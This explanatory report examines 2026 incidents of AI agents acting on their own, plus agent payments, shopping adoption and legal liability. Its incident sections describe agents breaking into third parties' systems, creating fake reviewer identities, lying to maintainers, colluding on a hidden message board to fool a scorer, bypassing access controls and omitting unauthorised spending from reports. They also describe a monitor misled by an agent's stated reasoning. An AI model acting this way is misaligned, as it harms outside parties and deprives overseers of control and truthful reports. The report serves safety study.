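A better experiment would keep the model the same and change one complement, which none of these tests did. For example, the same agent could try to run a small online business once with its owner's accounts and once without any accounts. The closest evidence is about the software around a model. On a software engineering test in late 2024, AISI found that the best such software raised success by almost 40% over the best model with only a minimal setup, though the gap has since narrowed.

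The answer also depends on the kind of harm. An agent needs more skill to support itself for months than agents had shown in these tests, so an ownerless agent from early 2026 would probably have failed even with a bank account. But an agent needs very little skill to leak an inbox. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could barely set up their own email, yet they did damage as soon as people gave them access. Permissions, rather than skill, already limited the harm that delegated agents like these could do, and a more capable model might have made fewer of the same mistakes.

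## Incidents of 2026: which barriers held and which failed

Several tests in 2026 turned into real attacks, so they are better evidence about real barriers than tests on a simulated bank or website. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one run in 23,500.

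Each run was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied it, although the prompt described it to Claude as simulated and without an internet connection.

### An account, an email address, a phone number and some money

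In one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It expected the fictional company to install the package. It could write the code easily enough, but it lacked almost everything else:

1. To publish the package, it needed a PyPI account.
2. To open the account, it needed an email address.
3. To get an email address, it needed a phone number.
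4. It couldn't find a free phone number, so it needed money.
5. It tried several ways to get money, including looking for cryptocurrency, and all of them failed.
6. It went back to step 2 and found a free email provider that asked for less and that PyPI had not blocked.

Anthropic's longer assessment, published on 9 September, shows how much this slowed the agent down. The agent spent about a quarter of its 1,881 actions, roughly actions 85 to 560, trying email providers and then looking for a phone number and money. It did not publish the package until around action 1,400.

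The payment barrier held. The agent reached a real checkout page for a $1 payment and entered a card number that developers use for testing. A human attacker would probably have had a phone and $1 to spend, so for a while the agent was limited by a lack of such resources rather than by skill.

But payment blocked only one route to an account. PyPI already refused addresses from some email providers, so the agent needed to find only one provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. If every provider that PyPI accepted had required a phone number, the agent would have had to get money, steal an account or give up on the package.

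PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, much faster than the weeks it took to close a spammer's merchant account. But 15 real systems had already run the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and the agent used them to get into the firm's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

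### Agents that needed no account

The agents in the other two July incidents had nothing to buy or sign up for. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company with nearly the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, reaching a database with several hundred rows of data, and in at least one run it deleted a user's account. It realised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

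The third incident involved an internal research model whose target shut down partway through the task. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems, then identified the company as real and stopped. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

In both incidents the models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time of its disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

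In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which made its task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it got into a third party's machine, found a password there that gave it administrator access, and read one person's private information.

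A working way to quit might well have prevented this. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with one change to its instructions: it could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it believed its environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of losing its target. Unlike most tools, a quit command seems to reduce the harm an agent can do, and it is very easy to provide.

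### False identities and a careful maintainer

On 28 July, two days before Anthropic's disclosure, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems and shut down the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run its hacking challenges 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of those runs.

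Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models didn't overstep in any of their 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It seems to have wrongly treated the project as connected to its task. Anyone with an account can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to accept it.

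The agent opened an account and proposed the change. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it then opened a second account, posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed its own code. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names. When someone publicly warned that the code contained malware, the agent denied it, and AISI found that it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code.

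GitHub's sign-up process did not stop the agent from creating two identities, but human review held. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. One wary member of the public ran the code to see what it did, and the agent briefly gained access to their computing environment, which they had isolated from everything else.

A system that counted people rather than accounts, like the iris-scanning scheme described earlier, might have exposed the false reviewer. But it would not have shown whether the code was safe, so a maintainer would still have needed to read it.

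Some agents also benefited from accounts that others had already opened. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found these instructions and used them. A sign-up check that takes an agent several hours to pass is a much weaker barrier if hundreds of others can share the account.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. It had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the challenge appeared impossible within its limits. But agents also went outside the limits in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

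### About 700 agents attack Hugging Face

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, when the isolation meant to contain them failed.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning, mostly with the help of other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

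OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Because of an oversight in the benchmark, many of these agents had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face because it held the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

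Cooperation let the agents do things that none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board. In effect, each agent gained hundreds of assistants, so limits designed for a single agent protected much less than OpenAI could have expected.

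The agents didn't need to pay for anything. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that they got past Hugging Face's access controls partly by using exposed login details. *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that agents also stole OpenAI's credentials and tampered with its cloud systems on 19 July.

### Agents that spent and mined cryptocurrency

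Grigera Naón's article is mainly about a smaller incident that reveals more about payments. On 26 June, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to get it running on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Transactions there require fees, paid in test tokens with little real value. Nobody had given the model a wallet or permission to spend anything.

The model first tried and failed to get free tokens from services for developers. It then checked 362 wallet addresses whose secret recovery phrases were public, found one with enough tokens and used it to pay the fees. In its written reasoning, it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens were worthless. It finished the task but left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the spending only three months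 later.

Mythos 5 failed to get a dollar, while this model found money within a single task, probably mainly because the test network is permissionless and spending the tokens didn't technically require the owner's consent. But people leave keys to test wallets in public because the tokens are nearly worthless. The incident shows that an agent may be willing to spend someone else's money, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an agent could steal a useful amount.

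An agent can also make money directly from computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME, which went outside its intended sandbox and mined cryptocurrency on chips meant for its training. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks didn't require it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, then checked its training logs and found that the alerts matched times when the agent was running code.

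In March, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described cryptocurrency as a pathway into the economy for AI agents. Mining avoids some of the obstacles to an agent earning money, because a miner needs no customers and no bank. But ROME's mining cost it nothing because Alibaba was paying for the chips. An ownerless agent would have to pay for its own, and if renting chips to mine with were reliably profitable, people would already be doing it on a scale that removed most of the profit. Mining is more promising for an agent that steals computing power.

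*Let It Flow* calls the mining a side effect of training, and nothing in its account shows that ROME was trying to support itself.

### Which barriers held

The table compares the eight incidents. "Held" means an agent tried to get past a barrier and couldn't, and "failed" means it got past. "Absent" means nobody had put the barrier in place, and "not tested" means the agent had no need to get past it. The tools column covers enforced limits on what an agent could do with its tools. Human review means a person had to approve an action before it took effect. Some entries are judgements, because the published accounts don't describe every control.

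| Incident | Payment | Identity | Tools | Sandbox | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a package on PyPI | Held | Failed | Absent | Failed | Absent |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | Not tested | Failed | Absent | Failed | Absent |
| Anthropic's research model loses its target | Not tested | Failed | Absent | Failed | Absent |
| Early Opus 4.6 can't quit | Not tested | Failed | Absent | Failed | Absent |
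| AISI's agents on GitHub | Not tested | Failed | Absent | Absent | Held |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Not tested | Failed | Failed | Failed | Absent |
| OpenAI's model spends test tokens | Failed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| ROME mines cryptocurrency | Not tested | Not tested | Absent | Failed | Absent |

AISI's sandbox is marked absent because it did not restrict the internet, although it did separate the agents from the institute's other systems.

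Identity checks failed in all six incidents where agents faced them. But these checks were weak: passwords, exposed login details, and sign-up pages that asked for little more than an email address. None of the agents had to show a passport or open a bank account, so the incidents provide almost no evidence about whether a know-your-customer check would have stopped them. The closest thing to a serious check was a phone number requirement, which stopped Mythos 5 until it found a way to avoid needing one.

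Human review was in place in only one incident. It worked, but another person had already warned that the code was malware. A maintainer who received a hundred proposals a day might not read each one as carefully.

Most of the testers had relied heavily on the sandbox. When it failed or was missing, they had little else to keep the agent out of other people's systems. In several incidents, the agent's run simply ended. Mythos 5's session on PyPI timed out, and Opus 4.6 used up its computing allowance. At Hugging Face, activity wound down after many of the agents' runs were terminated. Somebody else paid for the computers and models that all these agents used, and none of the agents came close to paying its own bills.

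### The cases nobody reports

The table probably makes barriers look weaker than they are, because it includes only agents that got past at least one barrier or faced none. An agent that gives up at a phone check harms no one and usually goes unreported.

Failures may also be undercounted, because some agents may have got past barriers without anyone noticing. OpenAI's public list of misaligned behaviour had 19 incidents by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. Fortune (2026) reports another case, in which independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a private message board for about two months.

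After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found no other case of similar or worse severity. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. But according to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of less prominent incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to record them systematically.

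The rates can't be compared across organisations because Anthropic's one run in 23,500 comes from tests that were mostly supposed to be offline, while AISI's one in 12 comes from tests that gave agents internet access from the start. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents reused other agents' accounts.

Most of these tests also differed from ordinary use, because the developers had removed safeguards they normally include in their products and the tasks called for hacking. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to block hacking requests would have stopped all of its first three incidents. In those incidents, a second safeguard, which reviews each action its coding agent proposes, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

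A third safeguard, an AI model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The agent kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, the share flagged rose to about 50%. Human reviewers who rely on an agent's own explanation might make the same mistake.

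Forlini describes an incident that happened outside a hacking test. An OpenAI model doing research requested hospital data from a government website, which blocked the request. The model questioned whether continuing would be ethical, then bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of data. A second model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers as correct.

### Operational failure or misaligned behaviour?

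In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a good case for this, since Anthropic had told the models to attack something, wrongly told them that everything was simulated, and set no limits on where they could look. The models used basic techniques and kept working on their assigned task. Willison makes a similar point about AISI, calling the result "entirely unsurprising" when agents had open internet access and no hacking filters.

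Anthropic revised its assessment in September and now thinks the models were also misaligned, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on and were reckless about possible harm. The strongest evidence comes from its experiments on Mythos 5, in which researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the PyPI run, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet.

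The researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. It abandoned that route only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Ignorance therefore explains only part of what Mythos 5 did.

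More evidence that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, which had already identified it as real. A notice on the company's system saying that access was forbidden reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the site from 69% to 23%, and a clear instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Stating what was off limits would have been a surprisingly good barrier for this model, but it worked less well for Mythos 5. That model stopped in 90% of replays if a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the reminder had come three turns earlier.

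The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because Wijk and colleagues found agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the word "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended and does not imply that the model had malicious goals. Yoshua Bengio suspects that training contributed. In an essay that Forlini quotes, he argues that a scoring program that fails to detect cheating rewards it, which makes further cheating more likely.

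Both explanations can be true. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, so that operational failure was necessary for them. But models also behaved very differently under the same conditions. At AISI, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, while five other models never did. Some of that gap could be due to ability, since a weaker model may not get far enough to overstep.

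Ability is a less convincing explanation for what happened with Anthropic's newer models. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to training that rewards a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It left some of this training out of Mythos 5, partly because it feared the training would make the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Whenever the newer models did something harmful, they said they thought the environment was fake, which was true in this test. This weakens the comparison and is hard to fix.

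Which explanation matters more depends on where people expect the next incident. If the main problem was how companies ran their tests, better isolation should solve most of it, and OpenAI has already blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. But the models that took the hospital data and spent the test tokens were doing ordinary work, and nobody had told them to attack anything. When they met an obstacle, they considered whether they were allowed to bypass it, then bypassed it. An agent doing delegated office work will meet obstacles like these far more often than it meets a hacking challenge, so its employer needs limits that hold even when the agent convinces itself that it may ignore them.

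## Agents in public use: purchases, rented servers and the speed of adoption

The organisations that ran those tests also paid for the agents' computers and models. An agent in public use has to get both some other way. In three cases from 2026, one agent bought them, one used its owner's account, and the makers of the third designed it to steal.

### An agent that rented a server

In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw rented a server from LNVPS, started a second agent on it and bought that agent access to a model from PayPerQ. It paid over the Lightning Network, a system for small, fast bitcoin payments. Alby, a maker of bitcoin wallets, publicised the case. It called the second agent a "child" and said neither company had sold to an autonomous AI before.

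Alby calls the case an experiment. The agent belonged to a developer named Roland, who discussed it with the podcaster Jake. Roland had built the agent as a personal assistant and given it a way to spend bitcoin, and the agent then did the ordering, paying and installing. MEXC's *An AI Just Spawned Its Own Child and Funded It With Crypto* (2026), on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, exaggerates the story by adding that "No human even knew it was happening."

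None of these accounts mentions the agent earning the money it spent. An agent without an income can run only until its money runs out, which happens sooner if a second agent shares the same funds. At the rough cost of $1 an hour given earlier, $500 would run one agent for about three weeks, or two agents for ten days.

Still, the case shows that an agent can get a server and a model without a card and, apparently, without an identity check. These are two of the things an ownerless agent needs, and some sellers already provide them to strangers. It is much less clear how many such sellers there are and whether they would keep serving an agent that caused trouble.

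An owner can also keep some control over a bitcoin wallet that an agent uses. On 11 February, Lightning Labs, which develops software for the Lightning Network, released payment tools for agents. The company's *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) recommends a remote signer, which keeps the secret keys on a different machine from the agent. The owner can stop the spending by switching off that machine, and the agent has no key to pass on to a copy of itself.

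### An agent with its owner's cloud account

DN42 is a network where hobbyists practise the techniques internet providers use to connect to one another. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators for help registering. It said its user wanted an index of the network and had given it an AWS key that would expire the following week.

According to Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the administrators then told the agent to read the registration guide. It later submitted a request of its own and set up servers on AWS. Some members, worried that it would scan their machines, amused themselves by trying to waste its traffic and trap it in useless work. The agent's owner shut it down after 24 hours and received an AWS bill for $6,531.30.

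This agent could run up its bill in May because its owner gave it an account with a working payment method and, it seems, no effective spending limit. The bill is not a sign of great ability, since the agent began by asking strangers to do its paperwork. Another agent had sent DN42 a correct registration two months earlier but never connected to the network, and there is no report of it costing anyone thousands of dollars.

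A hard limit of $100 would have prevented over 98% of the bill. The key was set to expire after a week, which was far too long. If the whole bill built up in that one day, six more days at the same rate would have added about $39,000.

### An agent that runs on other people's models

In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported a malicious agent designed to use other people's models without permission. Some people and firms run a model on their own server and leave it open to the internet. Poireault (2026) explains in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the agent looks for these models and sends its work to them, so the victim pays. Its makers also stay anonymous and have no account that a model company could close.

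The agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including stealing login details and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Symantec caught the agent with a decoy that looked like an exposed model. The decoy recorded the instructions but did not run the agent's tools, so the recording is good evidence of what the agent's makers intended but doesn't show how well it works.

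There are many possible victims. Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting open models. Many of these probably run models too small to direct an attack, but an agent needs only one capable model at a time. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker use exposed models to drive an automated hacking tool.

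In this case people misused an agent, but it matters for ownerless agents too. Running the model was by far the largest known cost for the blogging agent described earlier, so an agent that steals its model access and mines cryptocurrency on hijacked machines could cover its remaining costs with a very small income. It would not need any seller to accept its money, so payment and sign-up checks would hardly affect it.

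| Case | What the agent needed, and how it was to get it | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw "child" agent | A server and a model, bought with bitcoin | An identity check by either seller, or an empty wallet |
| DN42 | A cloud account, supplied by its owner | A spending limit on the account |
| Malicious agent | A model, taken from strangers | Owners securing their models |

### Has an ownerless agent paid its own way?

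None of these three is an ownerless agent that has supported itself for months, and nobody has confirmed that any other publicised case is one. The token-issuing agents of Spore.fun, described earlier, are perhaps the closest. To confirm such a case, someone would have to publish several months of an agent's income and bills and show that nobody had topped up its wallet or repaired it.

A message on the page of security expert Bruce Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, apparently from an AI agent, is a small piece of evidence that suggests why this is hard. It describes the agent's attempts to send email and earn money. According to the message, Google and Proton Mail accepted the agent's emails while stricter small providers refused them, and a job market for agents let it join with a cryptographic key it had created 30 seconds earlier, with no identity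 check.

But the advertised rewards added up to about twice the money the market held to pay them. The only job that paid out quickly enough required a stake of $13.27 for a chance to win $10.50. If the market returned the stake to winners, an agent would need to win more than 56% of the time to make a profit. If it kept the stake, even a winner would lose $2.77. The market was, in the message's words, "Open at the identity layer, closed at the capital layer," since an agent with an empty wallet couldn't take part in either case.

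This is one unverified message, and a person may have helped write it. If it is accurate, the agent was limited by a lack of starting money rather than by identity checks. A $20 gift from an enthusiast would remove that limit for a while, but it wouldn't help an agent that had to pass a passport check.

Most of the publicised cases come from enthusiasts and companies with something to sell. Alby, which publicised the "child" agent, sells payment tools for such agents. Its *Bitcoin payments in OpenClaw* promises that an agent with a wallet "becomes a sovereign participant in the global economy." An owner whose agent spent $30 and then stopped has little reason to write about it, so nobody can say whether Roland's agent was one success in ten attempts or one in ten thousand.

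Some cases could also go unreported, because a criminal whose agent was making money would keep quiet and a hosting company might not notice an agent with no owner. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that there are not many self-supporting agents, since large numbers would lead to complaints and unpaid bills, but it is weak evidence that there are none.

### Ten million shoppers in six weeks

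Delegated agents are much easier to count, because many of them now shop with their owners' money. Meta released its personal agent Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Two weeks later it topped Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. By 21 October more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent, and a quarter of them used it every day.

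Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. Stripe handled the payments for Meta. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Stripe had to raise the credit limits on the agents' spending in the first week because people were buying more than either company had expected. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Won Black Friday* that downloads had passed 20 million by late November.

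The best counts of agents' purchases come from Forter, which screens orders for fraud and can see completed purchases at the shops it serves. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) covers Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, and 16 times as many as in the first week of September. Their average order was $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

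Part of this growth comes from better detection, because Forter has been able to recognise Muse's orders only since 21 September (Faisal, 2026, *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week*). Muse accounted for 53% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday. Without it, orders would still have grown about 7.5-fold since early September (16 × 0.47), but some of that growth may also be due to Forter becoming better at recognising other agents.

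Agents' share of all shopping was still tiny, though estimates of their share of orders differ by a factor of about 25. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts it at one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) gives 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value.

Huxiu's figures are also inconsistent. If agents place 0.4% of orders and their average order is more than twice as large as human shoppers', they should account for about 0.9% of spending, but Huxiu puts their share at 0.2%. The order sizes and the percentages probably come from different groups of shops or use different definitions of an agent's order. We can safely conclude that agents placed well under 1% of online orders.

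Other numbers sound more impressive because they measure something else:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $75.8 billion in Cyber Week | Salesforce's forecast of "AI-driven" sales |
| 91% more AI traffic on Cyber Monday | Visits to US shops, whether or not anyone bought anything |
| 100 times as much agent traffic | Activity seen by Cheq, a company that sells agent verification |
| 197 times as many agent orders | Completed purchases at Forter's shops |

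The forecast, which the Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026) published before the sales began, must include many purchases in which AI only helped a person choose. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), the source of the 91% figure, reports that Americans spent $15.6 billion online that Monday. If agents accounted for 0.2% of this, they spent about $31 million. The Cheq figure, from Angelo's *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026), could rise without any extra purchases if each agent compared more shops.

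None of these sources includes a count of wrong or unauthorised purchases, so the harm from agents' shopping is unknown. But the average order is large enough for mistakes to matter. If 1% of Muse's first 10 million users had each received one unwanted $200 purchase, those users would have spent $20 million on them, before any refunds.

### Counts that are easy to inflate

Card purchases are fairly hard to fake in large numbers, because each one involves a bank and usually a shop with goods to deliver. Stablecoin payments through x402 are much easier to fake, since anyone can create both the buyer's wallet and the seller's.

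Suppose someone sends $100 from one wallet to another in one-cent payments, then returns it and starts again. After 100 rounds, the public record contains what look like a million purchases worth $10,000, but nobody has bought anything and the $100 is still there, minus fees. A company promoting a payment system, or someone promoting a cryptocurrency linked to it, might do this to make the system look popular.

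The raw total of x402 payments is therefore a poor measure of how much agents can buy. A careful count would exclude payments from wallets funded by the seller, and money that soon returned to where it started. It would also show how many unconnected sellers had customers.

Software counts have a milder version of the same problem. For example, the monthly download count for MCP software may include thousands of downloads of the same file by one company's automated systems.

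OpenClaw had more than 180,000 stars on GitHub by the time its creator, Peter Steinberger, gave the interview summarised in StationLM's *OpenClaw*. A star is a kind of bookmark, and many people who star a project never install it. The count is therefore good evidence that developers' interest grew quickly, but much weaker evidence of how many agents are running or what they can access.

### Which changes take weeks and which take years

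Willison dates the first code for OpenClaw to November 2025. By 3 February 2026, *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) had described OpenClaw's adoption as remarkably fast despite its technical limitations. Roland's agent rented its server that month. Banks and governments have moved more slowly. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Visa announced live agent payments across Europe in July 2026, with more than 30 banks and merchants. Visa had first announced its tools for shopping agents 15 months earlier.

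| Change | Time taken | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare drops its sign-up requirement for small deployments | One day | One company |
| Stripe raises credit limits for Muse | Less than a week after launch | Two companies |
| Muse reaches 10 million users | Six weeks | One company and its customers |
| OpenClaw goes from first code to wide use | Two to three months | One developer and volunteers |
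| Visa's agent payments go live across Europe | 15 months from the first announcement | A card network, banks and shops |
| The EU's first law on electronic identity takes effect | Two years from adoption | EU institutions and member states |

The times in the table leave out preparation. Meta must have worked on Muse long before September, and Cloudflare had to build its system before switching it on. But outsiders often can't see that work, so a seller or regulator may have only the time in the table to react.

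One company can usually make a change quickly if it can act alone and use existing systems. Muse could spread in weeks because its users already had cards and the shops already had websites. Changes tend to be slow when many organisations have to agree, or when each bank has to alter its own systems. Mastercard says all its card issuers in Europe can now support its agent payments, yet Denmark's first payment made entirely by an agent was still news when Birch reported it in late October.

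Shopping agents also did not need the slow changes. According to Forter, only 20% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through a protocol designed for agents, and the rest went through shops' ordinary web pages. Meta is developing a Personal Agent Protocol with partners including Shopify and Walmart, and its finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to eventually stop using websites the way people do. But more than 10 million people had set up Muse before that protocol was ready.

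Many of the changes that are quick to make, such as a new app or a higher credit limit, let agents do more, while many of the slower ones would help others identify agents and hold someone responsible for them. Birch points out that the card networks can confirm an agent is registered with them, but this doesn't give a shop portable, legally recognised proof of who is behind the agent and what that person authorised. So agents may have wide access for a year or more before most shops can check this.

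Companies can tighten rules quickly too. Meta could lower Muse's spending limits, or require approval for every purchase, in a single update. As long as Muse places about half of all agent orders, that change would affect more agents than most new standards would. Amazon and United Airlines decided to keep agents out without waiting for a standard. But Meta has a reason to loosen its rules instead, because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale.

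The rapid change that matters for ownerless agents may be much less visible than a popular app. For example, a hosting company could start accepting stablecoins without asking for a name, and only a few hundred customers might notice. Shopping figures would not record the change, because an ownerless agent looking for a server has little use for consumer goods. Companies that sell servers and model access would be best placed to notice it, and they could start by counting the customers who pay without proving who they are.

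## Legal liability: who answers when an agent does harm

Liability rules decide who pays when an agent on one of those rented servers robs a stranger. They also matter before any theft, because people who expect to pay for harm have a reason to take care, buy insurance or not deploy the agent at all. But victims have to find a responsible person or firm with enough money to pay.

### What a 10% chance of being caught is worth

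Suppose a firm's agent will cause $10 million of harm unless the firm pays for a precaution that prevents it. If the victims have a 10% chance of tracing the harm to the firm, the firm's expected liability is $1 million. A firm that cares only about money would pay $900,000 for the precaution but not $2 million, even though spending $2 million would prevent $10 million of harm.

The economist Steven Shavell described a further weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986): a defendant can't pay more than it owns. If H is the harm, A the firm's assets and p the chance that victims trace the harm and win in court, then

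expected cost to the firm = p × min(H, A)

For the same $10 million harm, this gives:

| Chance of tracing | Firm's assets | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 50% | $2 million | $1 million |

Better tracing helps with both firms, but larger awards help only with the richer one, since a firm with $2 million loses the same $2 million whether the judgment is for $10 million or $100 million. Shavell also showed that such firms have too little reason to insure. Full cover for this risk would cost about $1 million at a fair price, five times what the small firm expects to lose without it. Governments that want small firms to carry insurance therefore usually have to require it, as most do for drivers.

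Victims of an ownerless agent may have no one to sue, though they could try to pursue whoever released it, or perhaps the company that hosted it. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June 2026 meeting of lawyers and payment specialists, where one participant expected the question of an agent's identity to come down to who owns the hardware. If so, hosting companies would have a much stronger reason to check their customers. At present, EU law generally protects hosts from liability for customers' illegal content until they know about it, which encourages them to answer complaints but not to search for such content themselves.

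The roundtable also discussed requiring agents' backers to buy insurance or put up a stake for larger transactions. A stake is money that someone locks away in advance and loses if the agent breaks the rules. A stake would work even if nobody could find the owner, but only up to the amount locked away.

### Whose act is it?

In law, an agent is normally a person who acts for someone else, owes them duties and can be sued. Software can't owe duties or be sued, so courts have mostly treated it as its user's tool. Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviews the terms. A shop can therefore usually hold a customer to what the customer's agent ordered.

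Businesses have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which *Law at the Speed of AI* cites, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Software suppliers may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, had acted as the employers' agent.

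California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

The defence that a harm was unforeseeable may also become weak. Courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions. A firm that deploys an agent now should expect similar incidents, even if it can't predict what the agent will do. On this view, each published incident weakens the next defendant's case, which gives companies a reason to take care but also to keep their own incidents quiet.

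Contracts can affect whether the user or the developer ultimately pays for harm an agent does. A law firm whose commentary is reviewed in GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) expects courts to look first at the agent's terms of service, which will probably push as much responsibility as possible onto users. Such terms bind only the people who accept them, so they don't stop an outsider from suing the user or the developer.

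### Payments the user allowed and regrets

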